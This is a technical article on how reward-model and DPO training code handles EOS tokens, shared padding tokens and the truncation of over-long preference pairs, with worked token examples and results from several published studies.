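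A loader that adds the EOS token to every answer removes this cue, but it can also mark an unfinished answer as complete. Suppose a source model hit its generation limit and stopped mid-sentence. Annotators saw the unfinished text, and their label may well reflect that. If the loader then appends an EOS token, the reward model trains on an accurate label paired with the wrong ending. Developers can avoid this by recording why each answer stopped.

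### Adding the EOS token before truncation

An older data loader from ColossalAI, an open-source training library, joins the prompt, answer and EOS token into one string, which the tokeniser then cuts to a maximum length. It treats the chosen and rejected branches the same way, but if the tokeniser truncates from the right, it removes the EOS token first.

With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the preferred branch in the example with the 700-token prompt loses its last 77 tokens, including EOS, and the scoring position falls on the 324th token of the answer. The rejected branch fits and keeps its EOS token. After a prompt of this length, every answer longer than 323 tokens loses its EOS token and all others keep it, so the model can identify the branches that exceeded the limit by the missing token. The first section includes a calculation of how much weight a model might give such a feature.

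The same thing happens in ordinary fine-tuning. In *eos token is truncated when max_length is shorter than the total input*, a developer fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen2.5 reported that over-long inputs lost the template's closing marker. The reply recommended removing whole messages rather than leaving one incomplete. That works for long conversations, but a preference pair is unusable if its answer is removed.

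Loaders guard the final token in different ways. A change to one fine-tuning loader, titled *fix*, reserves one place for the EOS token before cutting the answer. Another approach is to cut first and then overwrite the last remaining token with EOS. A 2023 script for reward-model data by shahules786 adds EOS and shortens the prompt first, so the token survives unless the answer alone is too long. For the preferred branch in the example, the results are:

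| Method | Last token | Part of the answer that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Append EOS, then cut | Ordinary word | First 324 tokens |
| Reserve a place, cut, then append EOS | EOS | First 323 tokens |
| Cut, then overwrite the last token with EOS | EOS | First 323 tokens |
| Append EOS, then shorten the prompt by 77 tokens | EOS | All 400 tokens |
| Drop the pair, as TRL does by default | – | None |

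Reserving a place for the EOS token and overwriting the last token with it produce the same 1,024 tokens. Both fix the scoring position, since each score now comes from an EOS token, but the answer is still missing 77 tokens. The input contains a sentence that breaks off, followed by a token that marks the answer as complete. If annotators preferred the full answer, training raises the score of a version that stops mid-argument.

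Overwriting also makes truncation harder to detect. A reviewer who counts branches without a final EOS token will find none, although some answers have lost hundreds of tokens. To keep a count of truncated answers, the loader has to record the truncation before it overwrites anything. If the code overwrites the last token of every branch without first adding an EOS token, it also deletes a full stop or a word from answers that fitted within the limit.

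A stricter loader can check the last token after truncation and stop with an error if it is not EOS. This shows when truncation has removed the EOS token, but a single over-long answer then interrupts the run. If a chat template adds a newline after its closing marker, the loader has to remove that newline before the check, or every branch will fail. The next section covers which part of an over-long input to cut.

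### Two EOS tokens

A branch can end with two EOS tokens if the chat template closes the answer with one and the loader appends another. If the padding token is different from EOS, the first-padding and rightmost rules both read the score at the second EOS token. When both branches have the extra token, the model can't use it as a shortcut to tell them apart, but it learns to produce its score only after two EOS tokens. A policy normally stops at the first. In the procedure that Huang and colleagues describe, the script also replaces everything after the first EOS token with padding, so the reward model would score the policy's answers at the first EOS token, where it was never trained to produce a score.

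Some developers append the EOS token only if the text does not already end with it. If a newline follows the closing marker, the code appends a second EOS token after the newline. If the code strips the newline from only one branch, only the other branch gets the duplicate, and the number of EOS tokens becomes a cue. Comparing the last three token IDs in both branches would reveal either fault.

### One token for both EOS and padding

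Many language models have no padding token because training on continuous text doesn't require one. Training libraries often use the EOS token instead. According to *reward trainer*, a copy of TRL's documentation, TRL uses the tokeniser's padding token, or EOS if there is none. EasyDeL, another training library, does the same for its reward models.

A two-turn conversation shows how this can go wrong. Assume that the template puts one marker before each message and an EOS token after each answer, and count every word and punctuation mark as one token:

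| Position | Tokens |
|---|---|
| 1–7 | user marker, What, color, is, the, sky, ? |
| 8–11 | assistant marker, Blue, full stop, EOS |
| 12–16 | user marker, And, at, sunset, ? |
| 17–20 | assistant marker, Red, full stop, EOS |
| 21 onwards | padding |

The rejected branch differs only at position 18, where it has "Green". The scoring position depends on both the rule and the choice of padding token:

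| Rule | Separate padding token | EOS also used as padding |
|---|---|---|
| First padding token, one step back | 20, the final EOS | 10, the full stop after "Blue" |
| Rightmost token that is not padding | 20, the final EOS | 19, the full stop after "Red" |

When the same token serves as both EOS and padding, the first-padding rule treats the EOS token at position 11 as the start of the padding and takes both scores at position 10. A reward model's state at a token depends only on that token and those before it, and the first ten tokens are the same in both branches. The two scores are therefore equal, and the margin is exactly 0. The loss stays at 0.69, and the gradients of the two scores are identical and cancel, so the pair has no effect on the model.

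In a dataset where 30% of the pairs have several turns, the model would learn only from the other 70%. The loss would still fall, since single-turn pairs train normally, so developers might mistake the fault for a difficult dataset. Exact ties reveal the fault, because two different answers rarely get identical scores. Dropout hides these ties if developers leave it on, because it randomly switches off parts of the network during training and so adds small random differences between the two answers' scores. Huang and colleagues disable dropout for all their training.

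With some data formats, the fault also affects single-turn pairs. The script by shahules786 puts an EOS token after both the prompt and the answer. If EOS also served as padding, a search for the first padding token would stop at the last word of the user's question in every pair, and the reward model would learn nothing.

When the vwxyzjn script scores a policy's answers, it starts its search after the prompt and so avoids the earlier turns. With training pairs, it starts at the beginning. The same shared token would therefore give zero margins in reward-model training but apparently normal scores in policy training. The script also uses the token IDs to decide which tokens the model should ignore, so it would hide the EOS tokens of earlier turns.

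Hugging Face's rightmost rule avoids the tie because it reads the scores after "Red" and "Green". But the EOS token at position 20 comes after the scoring position and can't affect the score, so a finished answer and an interrupted one with the same words get the same score. In this configuration, the model can't use a missing EOS token as a shortcut, but it can learn to prefer finished answers to interrupted ones only from their wording. If the template adds a newline after the final EOS token, the rule selects the newline, and the EOS token can affect the score again.

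Shared tokens also caused false alarms in a Transformers check for padding on the right of a prompt. The check tested whether the prompt's last token was the padding token, so it failed when padding had the same ID as the EOS or BOS token, as in Alibaba's Qwen3. ManasVardhan and raushan corrected it to use the attention mask, which records which tokens are padding, whenever the mask is available.

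Huang and colleagues recommend a padding token separate from EOS so that the policy learns when to stop. Fine-tuning code usually excludes padding from the loss. If EOS is also the padding token, the code excludes the real EOS tokens too, and the model gets no training in when to stop. Huang and colleagues write that such models often don't stop at the end of a summary, while their own policies, trained with separate tokens, learned to end every summary.

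The effect may not be universal. In *PAD token set to EOS* (PereLluis13), a user of a published chat model pointed out that its training recipe should have excluded the template's end tokens from the loss, yet the model still seemed to produce them at the end of each turn. Nobody replied with an explanation, and the report contains no measurements. The model may have learned to end its turns in an earlier stage of training.

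A fine-tuned model can also fail to stop because its training answers had no EOS token. In *Learning to generate EOS tokens*, vwxyzjn traced the problem in some models to TRL's fine-tuning code, which did not always append the token to plain-text datasets. A policy that starts from such a model will often reach the generation limit.

### Answers that reach the generation limit

Software limits the length of each answer during policy training. In the reproduction by Huang and colleagues, the policy always produces 53 tokens, even if an EOS token comes earlier. The script then replaces everything after the first EOS token with padding and passes the result to the reward model. If none of the 53 tokens is EOS, the script adds no padding, so the score is read at the 53rd token, which is usually an ordinary word.

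Huang and colleagues call the score of such an answer undefined, because their reward model learned to produce scores only at EOS tokens. An undefined score need not be low. They print five summaries of one Reddit post with scores from their largest reward model:

| Summary | EOS token printed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Policy trained with the reward model | Yes | 2.87 |
| Policy trained with DPO | No | 1.35 |
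| Person's reference summary | Yes | −1.66 |
| Policy before preference training | Yes | −3.42 |
| Base model | No | −6.72 |

The base model's text breaks off mid-sentence and gets the lowest score. The DPO summary is also printed without an EOS token, yet it scores three points higher than the human-written summary. It may be a better summary, but without a trained scoring position, nobody can tell how much of its score of 1.35 reflects quality.

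Huang and colleagues address this problem by replacing the score of any answer without an EOS token with −1. They suspect that OpenAI's original code did the same, since earlier OpenAI work used a similar procedure. The replacement gives every answer a defined reward and discourages the policy from writing past the limit.

A score of −1 penalizes an unfinished answer only if finished answers score higher. A Bradley–Terry model has no natural zero, so −1 can be a severe penalty for one model and a mild one for another. On the validation data of Huang and colleagues, the average score was 4.8 for the largest model and 0.9 for the 2.8-billion-parameter model. To set a common zero, they shift the scores so that human-written reference summaries average 0. Scores for individual prompts can still be far from that dataset-wide average. For the Reddit post above, both the reference summary and the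 summary from the policy before preference training score below −1. A policy that wrote summaries of that quality would score higher by running to the length limit than by finishing.

In their experiments this apparently did no lasting harm, since the trained policies learned to end their summaries. The risk is greater when most finished answers score below −1, for instance on difficult prompts or early in training. Developers can reduce this risk by choosing the penalty after checking the scores of finished answers, or by setting it below the lowest score.

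A fixed penalty also makes the score drop suddenly at the length limit. A summary with its EOS token at position 53 keeps its full score, while one that is a single token longer gets −1, however good it is. Developers could instead increase the penalty gradually as the answer approaches the limit, for example by subtracting 0.1 for each of the last ten tokens before it. This would reward the policy for shortening its answers before they reach the limit. But it would also lower the scores of some finished answers, adding a preference for short answers that annotators may not share.

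Leaving interrupted answers out of the update avoids choosing an arbitrary number. This seems reasonable when a good answer might have run out of space, as in a long mathematical solution. But then nothing directly discourages the policy from writing overlong answers, and the computation spent on the interrupted ones is wasted. A higher length limit reduces the number of interrupted answers under any of these methods, though a policy that has never learned to stop will reach that limit too.

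### What happens when every token earns a reward

The policy usually gets the reward model's score only at the EOS token. Huang and colleagues train with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm. In one answer they print, the EOS token receives 4.50, and the other tokens receive only small adjustments that keep the policy close to its starting point. *Self-Rewarding PPO* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) also uses PPO but tried a reward at every token.

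Their reward does not come from a preference model. It compares the probability of an answer under a fine-tuned model with its probability under the base model from which that model came:

$$\tilde r(x, y) = \log\frac{p_{\text{tuned}}(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_j \log\frac{p_{\text{tuned}}(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})}{p_{\text{base}}(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})}.$$

Here $y_j$ is the answer's $j$-th token and $y_{<j}$ is the tokens before it. When Zhang and colleagues gave each term of the sum as a reward at its own token, the answers kept getting longer and their quality fell. Almost every token received a reward of zero or more, and the EOS token's reward did not stand out. When they instead gave the whole sum at the EOS token, the answers stopped getting longer.

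Their explanation is that the policy no longer had an incentive to continue. This is incomplete, because the equation shows that both versions give the same total reward for the same answer, and an extra token with a positive reward raises that total in either case. The timing of the reward can still matter. PPO estimates how much each token contributed, and it can discount later rewards. If it does, a single reward at the end counts for less in a longer answer. The change may have worked through these estimates. Zhang and colleagues show a training curve for the per-token version but do not test the possible causes separately.

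Their final formula also gives the full reward at the last token when an answer has no EOS token, which works because the ratio of probabilities is defined for any text, finished or not. A preference-trained reward model lacks this property, and its numbers at ordinary tokens would make poor rewards. In the example Huang and colleagues print, the numbers at the first six tokens add up to −33.79. A policy that received these numbers as rewards would probably learn to stop as early as possible, the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues observed.

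### If the preferred answers lacked EOS

The faults in reward-model training can interact with the way over-long answers are treated. No published experiment appears to have tested this, so what follows is inference.

Suppose a loader added EOS tokens before truncation, and annotators often preferred the long answers. Truncation then removed the EOS token from some preferred branches, so they ended at an ordinary word. Because the loss covered ordinary words in these branches, the scores of interrupted answers are no longer undefined in the sense of Huang and colleagues, but they are too high. With the weight from the first section's example, an interrupted answer would score 0.85 more than an otherwise equal finished one.

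If developers used these scores without a penalty, every answer that reached the generation limit would receive the bonus. Policy training reinforces answers that score above average, so the policy would produce the EOS token less and less often, and its answers would grow until most reached the limit. An observer might mistake this for an ordinary preference for length. To check, developers could append an EOS token to the interrupted answers and score them again. A drop of about the size of the bonus would suggest that the missing token was the cause, although a model that had rarely seen such endings might respond to them in other ways.

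Replacing the score of unfinished answers with −1 would prevent this, because the policy would never receive the bonus. But the reward model would still contain the error, which would reappear wherever developers used the raw scores, such as to pick the best of several answers.

The −1 penalty would not help if the loader had overwritten the last token with EOS. The preferred branches would then have ended mid-sentence with an EOS token, and the reward model could learn to favour that ending. A policy can produce the same ending at any length, and it would keep the bonus because the penalty does not apply to answers that contain an EOS token.

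## Choosing what to cut when a pair is too long

A length limit applies to the prompt and the answer together, so one branch of a pair can exceed it while the other fits. Suppose that a prompt has 700 tokens, the preferred answer 500 and the rejected answer 250, counting all special tokens, and that the limit is 1,024. The rejected branch has 950 tokens and fits. The preferred branch has 1,200, which is 176 too many. Developers can shorten the answer, shorten the prompt, drop the pair or raise the limit:

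| Option | Preferred branch (prompt + answer) | Rejected branch (prompt + answer) |
|---|---|---|
| Right truncation | 700 + 324 | 700 + 250 |
| Left truncation | 524 + 500 | 700 + 250 |
| Cut both prompts to 524 tokens | 524 + 500 | 524 + 250 |
| Remove a 200-token paragraph from both prompts | 500 + 500 | 500 + 250 |
| Keep the same share of both answers | 700 + 324 | 700 + 162 |
| Drop the pair | – | – |
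| Raise the limit to 1,200 | 700 + 500 | 700 + 250 |

### Cutting only the branch that is too long

Right truncation removes the last 176 tokens of the preferred answer, including its conclusion and its EOS token, so the scoring position moves to an ordinary word. The rejected answer stays whole. Suppose the prompt asked for a total, which the preferred answer gave correctly in its last paragraph and the rejected answer got wrong. After truncation, a calculation without a result is labelled as better than a complete answer with a wrong result. The model can fit that label by favouring answers that give no result. The difference in length between the two inputs also shrinks from 250 tokens to 74.

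Left truncation keeps both answers whole and removes 176 tokens from the start of the preferred branch, so the two answers follow different prompts. The preferred branch loses its opening markers and any system message, and it probably begins in the middle of a sentence. The model can use that beginning as a shortcut, just as it can use a missing ending, because it shows which branch had the longer answer. The lost text may also have contained an instruction, such as a request to answer in French, without which a French answer looks like a mistake.

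### Cutting both prompts

To keep the branches comparable, the software can shorten both prompts to the length that the longer answer allows. With a limit of $L$ tokens and answers of $n_c$ and $n_r$ tokens, that length is

$$B = L - \max(n_c, n_r) = 1024 - 500 = 524.$$

Both answers stay whole and follow the same 524 prompt tokens. The rejected branch had room for another 176 prompt tokens, but loses them so that its prompt matches the other branch's. If the annotators' choice depended on something in those tokens, the model no longer has the information behind it. That makes the label harder to learn, but it doesn't favour either branch. The software should shorten the text before it applies the chat template, so that the template's markers aren't cut.

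The best part of a prompt to cut depends on what the prompt contains. In a long conversation, the oldest turns are often the least important. A prompt that contains a document usually has its instructions before or after it, so cutting from the middle does less damage than cutting from either end.

Cutting to an exact number of tokens usually splits a sentence. The summarisation code of Huang and colleagues avoids this by removing the last paragraph instead. If the last paragraph of the 700-token prompt had 200 tokens, this rule would leave 500, which is 24 fewer than the limit allows. The rule suits summarisation because the request for a summary comes after the post and is kept. In an ordinary chat prompt, the last paragraph may well be the question, so the rule could remove it.

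That code applies the same prompt limit regardless of summary length, which has an advantage over calculating $B$ for each pair. When developers compare several answers to one prompt after training, they usually score each answer separately. If the prompt limit depended on the answer's length, long answers would be scored with less of the prompt than short answers, and the difference between the branches would return.

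### Raising the limit

With a limit of 1,200 tokens, nothing in this pair needs cutting. Rows of 1,200 tokens take up 17% more space than rows of 1,024. The part of the model that relates tokens to each other, called attention, compares every token with every other in its plain form, so its table of comparisons grows by 37%. *reducing memory*, a copy of a guide for TRL users, warns that a high limit can cause memory spikes and that, without special batching, many tokens will be padding.

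Developers can avoid some of this memory use. According to *reward trainer*, TRL's reward trainer uses gradient checkpointing by default, which recomputes intermediate results instead of storing them, and developers can move stored results from the graphics processor to the CPU. Grouping branches of similar length reduces padding. The 1,024-token limit is a software default, and many current models can accept far longer inputs.

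### When the prompt fills the limit

Right truncation fails completely if the prompt alone has 1,024 tokens or more, because it removes both answers and leaves the same first 1,024 tokens of the prompt in both branches. The margin is therefore exactly 0, and the loss stays at $\log 2$, about 0.69. The model learns nothing from the pair, as with the ties caused by a shared EOS and padding token. If 10% of a dataset consists of such pairs, the average loss cannot fall below about 0.07.

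A slightly shorter prompt may cause the same fault. A 1,010-token prompt leaves only 14 tokens of each answer, so if both answers open with the same polite sentence, the branches are still identical. TRL's reward trainer turns off dropout by default, so these pairs would show up as exact ties in its scores.

Left truncation can instead remove the whole prompt from one branch. With a 1,024-token limit, if the preferred answer had 1,100 tokens, its branch would lose the prompt and the first 76 tokens of the answer, while the rejected branch would keep its prompt.

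Cutting tokens from the start can also leave nothing but padding if the batch was padded first. According to the bug report *keep_end can cause NaNs in output logs*, version 0.16.0 of TRL's DPO trainer padded each batch and then kept only its last 1,024 positions. Suppose one answer in a batch has 1,300 tokens and another has 250. The software adds 1,050 padding tokens after the shorter answer, so the last 1,024 positions of that row are all padding. The user who reported the bug noticed it because invalid values appeared in the log. A reward model might instead return a score for the padding. Hugging Face now tells users who write their own batching code for this trainer to truncate before padding.

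### A direct comparison of truncation sides

In *Everyone Deserves a Reward*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2023) tested how accuracy depends on which side of the text is truncated. They trained reward models from LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, on about 91,000 pairs labelled for helpfulness or harmlessness, with a limit of 512 tokens and one pass through the data. They then measured how often each model ranked pairs correctly, both on held-out pairs and on two datasets not used in training: WebGPT, which has people's ratings of answers to questions, and GPT-4-LLM, which has GPT-4's ratings of answers from several models.

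They compared three combinations of padding and truncation:

| Padding | Truncation | Helpful and harmless pairs | WebGPT | GPT-4-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Left | Best | Best | Best |
| Left | Left | Close to the best | Clearly below the best | Worst |
| Right | Right | Worst | Below the best | Slightly above the worst |

Cheng and colleagues plotted these results but did not give the numbers. They do report final accuracies for their standard model, which used left truncation, of 73.0% on helpful pairs, 72.5% on harmless pairs, 64.0% on WebGPT and 90.8% on GPT-4-LLM.

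Two of the combinations differ only in which side they truncate, and left truncation did better on every test set. Keeping the whole answer apparently helped more than keeping the start of the prompt. A lost EOS token probably doesn't explain the difference, because Cheng and colleagues read the score at the last token of the text. In their tests, this worked better than reading it at the EOS token, which LLaMA had not learned to use.

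The comparison is weaker than it looks, however, because changing only the padding side also produced clear gaps on WebGPT and GPT-4-LLM, and padding should hardly affect the score if the software handles it correctly. Either the code had a padding fault or accuracy varied that much between training runs, and either would make the gap between truncation sides harder to interpret. Cheng and colleagues suggest that right padding and left truncation match how LLaMA was originally trained, but they did not test this.

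The paper also doesn't report how many inputs exceeded 512 tokens, so the effect per truncated pair is unknown. The experiment did not test left padding with right truncation, equal cuts to both prompts, or dropping overlong pairs. It supports left truncation over right truncation for one model and one training set, but it does not show whether either is better than treating the branches equally.

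### Training on the beginnings of answers

A later experiment seems to point the other way. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, removed the ends of all answers in several preference datasets and trained a Bradley–Terry reward model on what remained. They started from a version of Google's Gemma with 2 billion parameters and tested the results on RewardBench. Overall accuracy depended on the share of each answer that they kept:

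| Training data | Full answers | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.85% | 75.88% | 76.35% | 70.00% | 69.92% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.91% | 73.27% | 71.94% | 70.18% | 63.55% |
| RLHFlow | 65.96% | 72.16% | 69.71% | 62.44% | 55.62% |
| SHP | 70.08% | 70.56% | 69.89% | 68.82% | 67.12% |

When only the first half of each answer was kept, accuracy stayed within a percentage point of the full-data result for three datasets and rose by six points for the fourth. Accuracy fell for every dataset when only a quarter was kept. Qi and colleagues added SHP, whose answers were written by people, to check whether the pattern came from the way language models write, and found much the same result.

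They also trained separate models for four of the qualities rated in UltraFeedback: helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness. Average test accuracy was 88% with full answers, 87% with the first 40% of each answer, and still 70.5% with the first 10%.

The pattern extended to DPO. Qi and colleagues used it to train Llama 3.1 8B on the Skywork pairs. The model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 21.45% before training to 24.90% with full answers and 25.19% with only the first half of each answer. With only the first quarter, it was 21.13%, no better than before training.

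The beginning of an answer carries so much information partly because many differences between answers appear early. A refusal, a misunderstood question or an answer in the wrong language is obvious from the first sentence. But the opening can also reveal the answer's source, which the reward model can use as a shortcut. High accuracy with short beginnings doesn't show which of these explains the result.

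The Skywork total also hides two large changes that offset each other and left it nearly the same. When only the first 40% of each answer was used instead of the full answer, accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 80.7% to 70.4%, while accuracy on reasoning rose from 70.4% to 81.0%.

### Why an equal share is different from a fixed limit

Although these experiments truncate answers on the right, they do not show that a fixed limit is safe. Their formulas keep the same number of tokens from both answers, but the experiments kept the same percentage. At 40%, the answers in the constructed pair would be 200 and 100 tokens long. Both would probably stop mid-sentence and lack a conclusion, so an interrupted ending would not distinguish them. The longer answer would also still be twice as long as the other.

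A limit of 1,024 tokens cuts the preferred answer to 324 tokens and leaves the rejected answer complete at 250. Qi and colleagues removed more text than this, but from both answers. Their results show that a model can learn a good deal from the beginnings of answers alone, but not what it learns when only one answer is cut off.

Keeping an equal share of each answer still causes a problem in later use, because the reward model never sees a finished answer during training. A policy could write a good opening and then make mistakes that the reward model has had no chance to learn about. Qi and colleagues warn that training on truncated data is "shallow alignment" that improves test scores but may move models further from human values. They present the results as evidence of a weakness in current training methods and have no theory of which parts of an answer determine people's preferences.

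### When the result comes last

Mathematics is a natural test of this finding, because a solution can begin well and end with the wrong number. In the reasoning category of RewardBench, which includes mathematics and programming, Qi and colleagues obtained these accuracies:

| Training data | Full answers | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 70.4% | 77.7% | 81.0% | 70.6% | 74.5% |
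| UltraFeedback | 70.6% | 69.0% | 66.8% | 68.9% | 56.5% |
| RLHFlow | 59.8% | 83.7% | 78.9% | 62.5% | 57.2% |
| SHP | 56.2% | 55.3% | 54.4% | 55.9% | 54.5% |

The RLHFlow model's accuracy on reasoning rose by 24 points when half of each answer was removed, but probably not because the cut made it a better judge of reasoning. The Skywork figures fall by ten points and then rise by four as the answers get shorter, which suggests that results vary widely between training runs. Training can also change accuracy by altering how a model responds to the different answer formats that Wu and colleagues found in RewardBench's mathematics pairs.

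*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) provides a more direct test by giving trained reward models incomplete inputs. A policy wrote several solutions to each mathematics problem, and the researchers checked whether the reward model's highest-scoring solution had the correct final answer. They altered the input only for this selection step. The policies were a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained for mathematics and a general 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

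The table shows average accuracy over four sets of problems when the reward model chose from eight solutions. In the last column, each solution came with the question for a different problem.

| Reward model | No selection | Full input | No question | First half of steps removed | Second half of steps removed | Wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5B | 64.4% | 66.2% | 66.0% | 65.5% | 64.2% | 65.2% |
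| Skywork, 7B | 64.4% | 66.7% | 65.8% | 66.2% | 64.3% | 64.4% |
| Llama, 8B, trained on whole solutions | 24.8% | 35.2% | 32.2% | 32.2% | 32.6% | 24.0% |
| Llama, 8B, trained on individual steps | 24.8% | 33.0% | 31.1% | 30.8% | 29.7% | 23.2% |

Removing the second half of the steps eliminated the benefit of both Skywork models, which then did no better than the policy without any selection. The Llama models lost less. The one trained on whole solutions improved accuracy by 10.4 points when it read the full input and by 7.8 points when it read only the first half. This partly supports Qi and colleagues, since a solution's opening steps can predict whether it will reach the right answer, but the endings clearly contained information that the openings did not.

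These figures are also noisy. On MATH500, one of the four problem sets, the smaller Skywork model was more accurate without the second half of each solution (87.0%) than with it (84.6%). All the solutions lost the same share of their steps, so the experiment does not show how the models would compare an interrupted solution with a complete one, as right truncation would require.

### When the question is missing

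The same experiment is relevant to left truncation, which removes part or all of the prompt. The reward models still helped select better solutions without the question, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the question has little influence. They argue that reward models score solutions on internal consistency rather than on whether they answer the question.

The results only partly support this. With the full input, the Llama model trained on whole solutions added 10.4 points to the policy's accuracy. Without the question, it added 7.4, nearly 30% less. The 7B Skywork model's gain, only 2.3 points with the full input, fell by almost 40%. These losses are small only relative to the policy's total accuracy.

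Giving the models the wrong question did more harm than removing the question. Three of the four models then performed no better than the policy alone, and both Llama models did worse. A reward model that ignored the question would not be affected by the change. Xu and colleagues also replaced the numbers in each question with random ones. For the smaller Skywork model, this generally changed the scores more than removing the question did, especially on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

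A simpler explanation is that mathematical solutions often repeat the question. A solution that begins by listing the speed and distance of a train contains most of the information in the question. The model can use that information if the question is missing, but if a different question is in its place, the solution contradicts it. An answer to "Which of these two drafts is better?" may repeat far less of the prompt, in which case losing the drafts would matter more.

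All four reward models estimated whether a solution was correct and did not learn from preference pairs, so their scores may depend on the prompt differently from a Bradley–Terry model's. The experiment also altered the input only after training, and in the same way for every solution to a problem.

Left truncation may change the meaning of a prompt. In the constructed example, it removes the first 176 of the prompt's 700 tokens and keeps the other 524. If the removed tokens asked for a summary of one of three documents and the rest contained all three, a good answer would appear to ignore two of them. The comparison between a missing and a wrong question suggests that a partly cut prompt like this could do more harm than a missing one, though Xu and colleagues did not test partial cuts.

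### What current libraries do

TRL's two trainers handle over-long inputs differently. The reward trainer drops a pair if either branch exceeds the limit, though according to Hugging Face, setting the limit to `None` turns this filter off. EasyDeL's reward trainer also filters out over-long sequences, and both have a default limit of 1,024 tokens.

TRL's DPO trainer truncates instead, also at 1,024 tokens by default. *dpo trainer*, a copy of earlier documentation, lists two options: `keep_start`, which cuts from the right and was the default, and `keep_end`, which cuts from the left. According to its current documentation, Hugging Face supports only `keep_start` and plans to remove `keep_end` in version 2.0.0.

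The change followed a discussion in March and April 2026, which began when albertvillanova (2026) proposed always truncating on the right in *Remove truncation_mode from DPO*. Another maintainer, qgallouedec, compared other training libraries. Torchtune truncated on the right by default but offered left truncation, LLaMA-Factory mostly kept the start of the sequence, and Axolotl dropped over-long pairs. OpenRLHF truncated and then forced the last token to be EOS, which hides the cut. The maintainers closed the proposal and kept the setting, partly because they wanted to later add an option to drop over-long examples. In qgallouedec's view, dropping makes more sense than truncating.

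Right truncation does less damage in DPO than in reward modelling. DPO adds up the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens, and those of the first 324 tokens don't depend on what comes after them, so truncation removes 176 terms from the sum and leaves the others unchanged. A reward model produces a single score at the end of the input, so truncation changes both the position of that score and the context it is based on. A truncation setting copied from a DPO project may therefore do more damage in reward-model training than it did in the original project.

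Hugging Face also advises turning the limit off when training DPO models on images, because truncation can remove image tokens and cause errors. For text, Cerebras documents a library for fine-tuning on single answers that by default tries to preserve the response. This is sensible when each prompt has one answer, but with a preference pair it would shorten the prompt in one branch and not in the other.

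### Which pairs a filter removes

Dropping a pair that is too long avoids processing its two branches differently, but the dropped pairs are not a random sample. Suppose a dataset has 2,000 programming pairs and 8,000 chat pairs, and 40% of the programming pairs and 5% of the chat pairs exceed the limit. Dropping them leaves 1,200 programming pairs and 7,600 chat pairs, so programming falls from 20% of the data to 14%. The remaining programming tasks are also the shorter and perhaps easier ones.

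A filter also leaves less room for the answer when the prompt is longer. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, a 100-token prompt can have answers of up to 924 tokens, but a 700-token prompt can only have answers of up to 324. The reward model is therefore never trained on long answers to long prompts. If the policy later writes one, the reward model has to score it using what it learned from other combinations of lengths.

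Removing long pairs leaves a gap in the data, which does less harm than introducing a shortcut the model could learn. TRL's filter checks both branches and ignores the label, so it doesn't change which answer is preferred in any remaining pair. The model can still learn the annotators' preferences correctly for the kinds of input that remain. Its scores for longer inputs may be poor, but the filter doesn't systematically raise or lower them.

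A filter that checks only one branch is much worse. In the first section's example, 1,500 pairs had exactly one over-long answer, and annotators preferred that answer in 1,050 of them. A filter that checked only the preferred branch would drop those 1,050 pairs and keep only the 450 in which the over-long answer was rejected. The model could then learn to penalise very long answers, although annotators preferred them in 70% of the 1,500 pairs.

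### A rule for choosing

The available experiments do not compare all the options in the table, so the choice depends mainly on which ones treat the branches equally. The best first step is to raise the length limit until nearly all branches fit, because this is the only option that preserves the text the annotators read. A Hugging Face tool shows the distribution of sequence lengths, which helps to find the point where a higher limit would fit few additional pairs.

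For the pairs that still don't fit, developers can shorten the prompt if it contains text not needed to judge the answers, such as old turns or part of a long document. They should remove whole messages or paragraphs before applying the template and use the same shortened prompt in both branches. If the prompt has no such text, or if one answer exceeds the limit by itself, dropping the pair is better than cutting an answer. The filter that drops pairs must check both branches and ignore the label. If it removes much of the data for one type of task, developers should raise the limit further or collect shorter examples of that task.

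Truncating only the branch that exceeds the limit is best avoided, whether from the left or the right. If a library allows nothing else, Cheng and colleagues' results give a modest reason to prefer left truncation, as long as it removes only a small part of the prompt.

The same limits should apply when the reward model scores a policy's answers. Developers can set separate maximums for the prompt and the answer that together stay within the total limit. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, they could allow 524 for the prompt and 500 for the answer, including special tokens. Every answer to a prompt would then follow the same prompt text, and the scoring code would never need to cut an answer.

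## How length differences teach a preference for long answers

Even when no answer is truncated, the two answers in a preference pair usually differ in length, and the preferred one is more often the longer. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, compared answer lengths in 14 widely used preference datasets and found that preferred answers were generally longer than rejected ones. The datasets are not independent, since two are versions of UltraFeedback and another combines several collections. In at least one dataset, a reward model rather than a person chose the preferred answer.

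*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured the skew in three datasets by testing a rule that always picks the longer answer. WebGPT has answers to general questions, labelled by people. Stack has answers to technical questions from the Stack Exchange websites, with labels based on upvotes. RLCD has conversations in which a language model wrote one answer under a prompt for good answers and the other under a prompt for bad ones. The last column uses the formula from the first section, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, to show the bonus a reward model would give the longer answer if nothing else separated the answers in each pair.

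| Dataset | Accuracy of always picking the longer answer | Implied bonus |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.23 |
| Stack | 59.6% | 0.39 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.54 |

These skews are modest, and average lengths can make them look even smaller. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examines human preference data in which preferred answers average 956 characters and rejected answers 940, a difference of less than 2%.

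The preference for longer answers also has limits. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of multilingual evaluation, found that people slightly favoured the longer answer, and more so as the difference in length grew, but that the effect weakened once the difference exceeded 100 words. *Cheems* (2025), which covers Chinese reward models, reports that people slightly favoured the longer answer when the difference was moderate and the shorter one when it was very large.

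### When length is a fair sign of quality

An answer that lists four causes of a war is usually longer than one that lists two, and an annotator who wants to understand the war has good reason to prefer it. The extra length is then a by-product of the additional causes, which are what the annotator valued. But if the question is whether a particular tweet is offensive, a few sentences are enough, and another 500 words add little.

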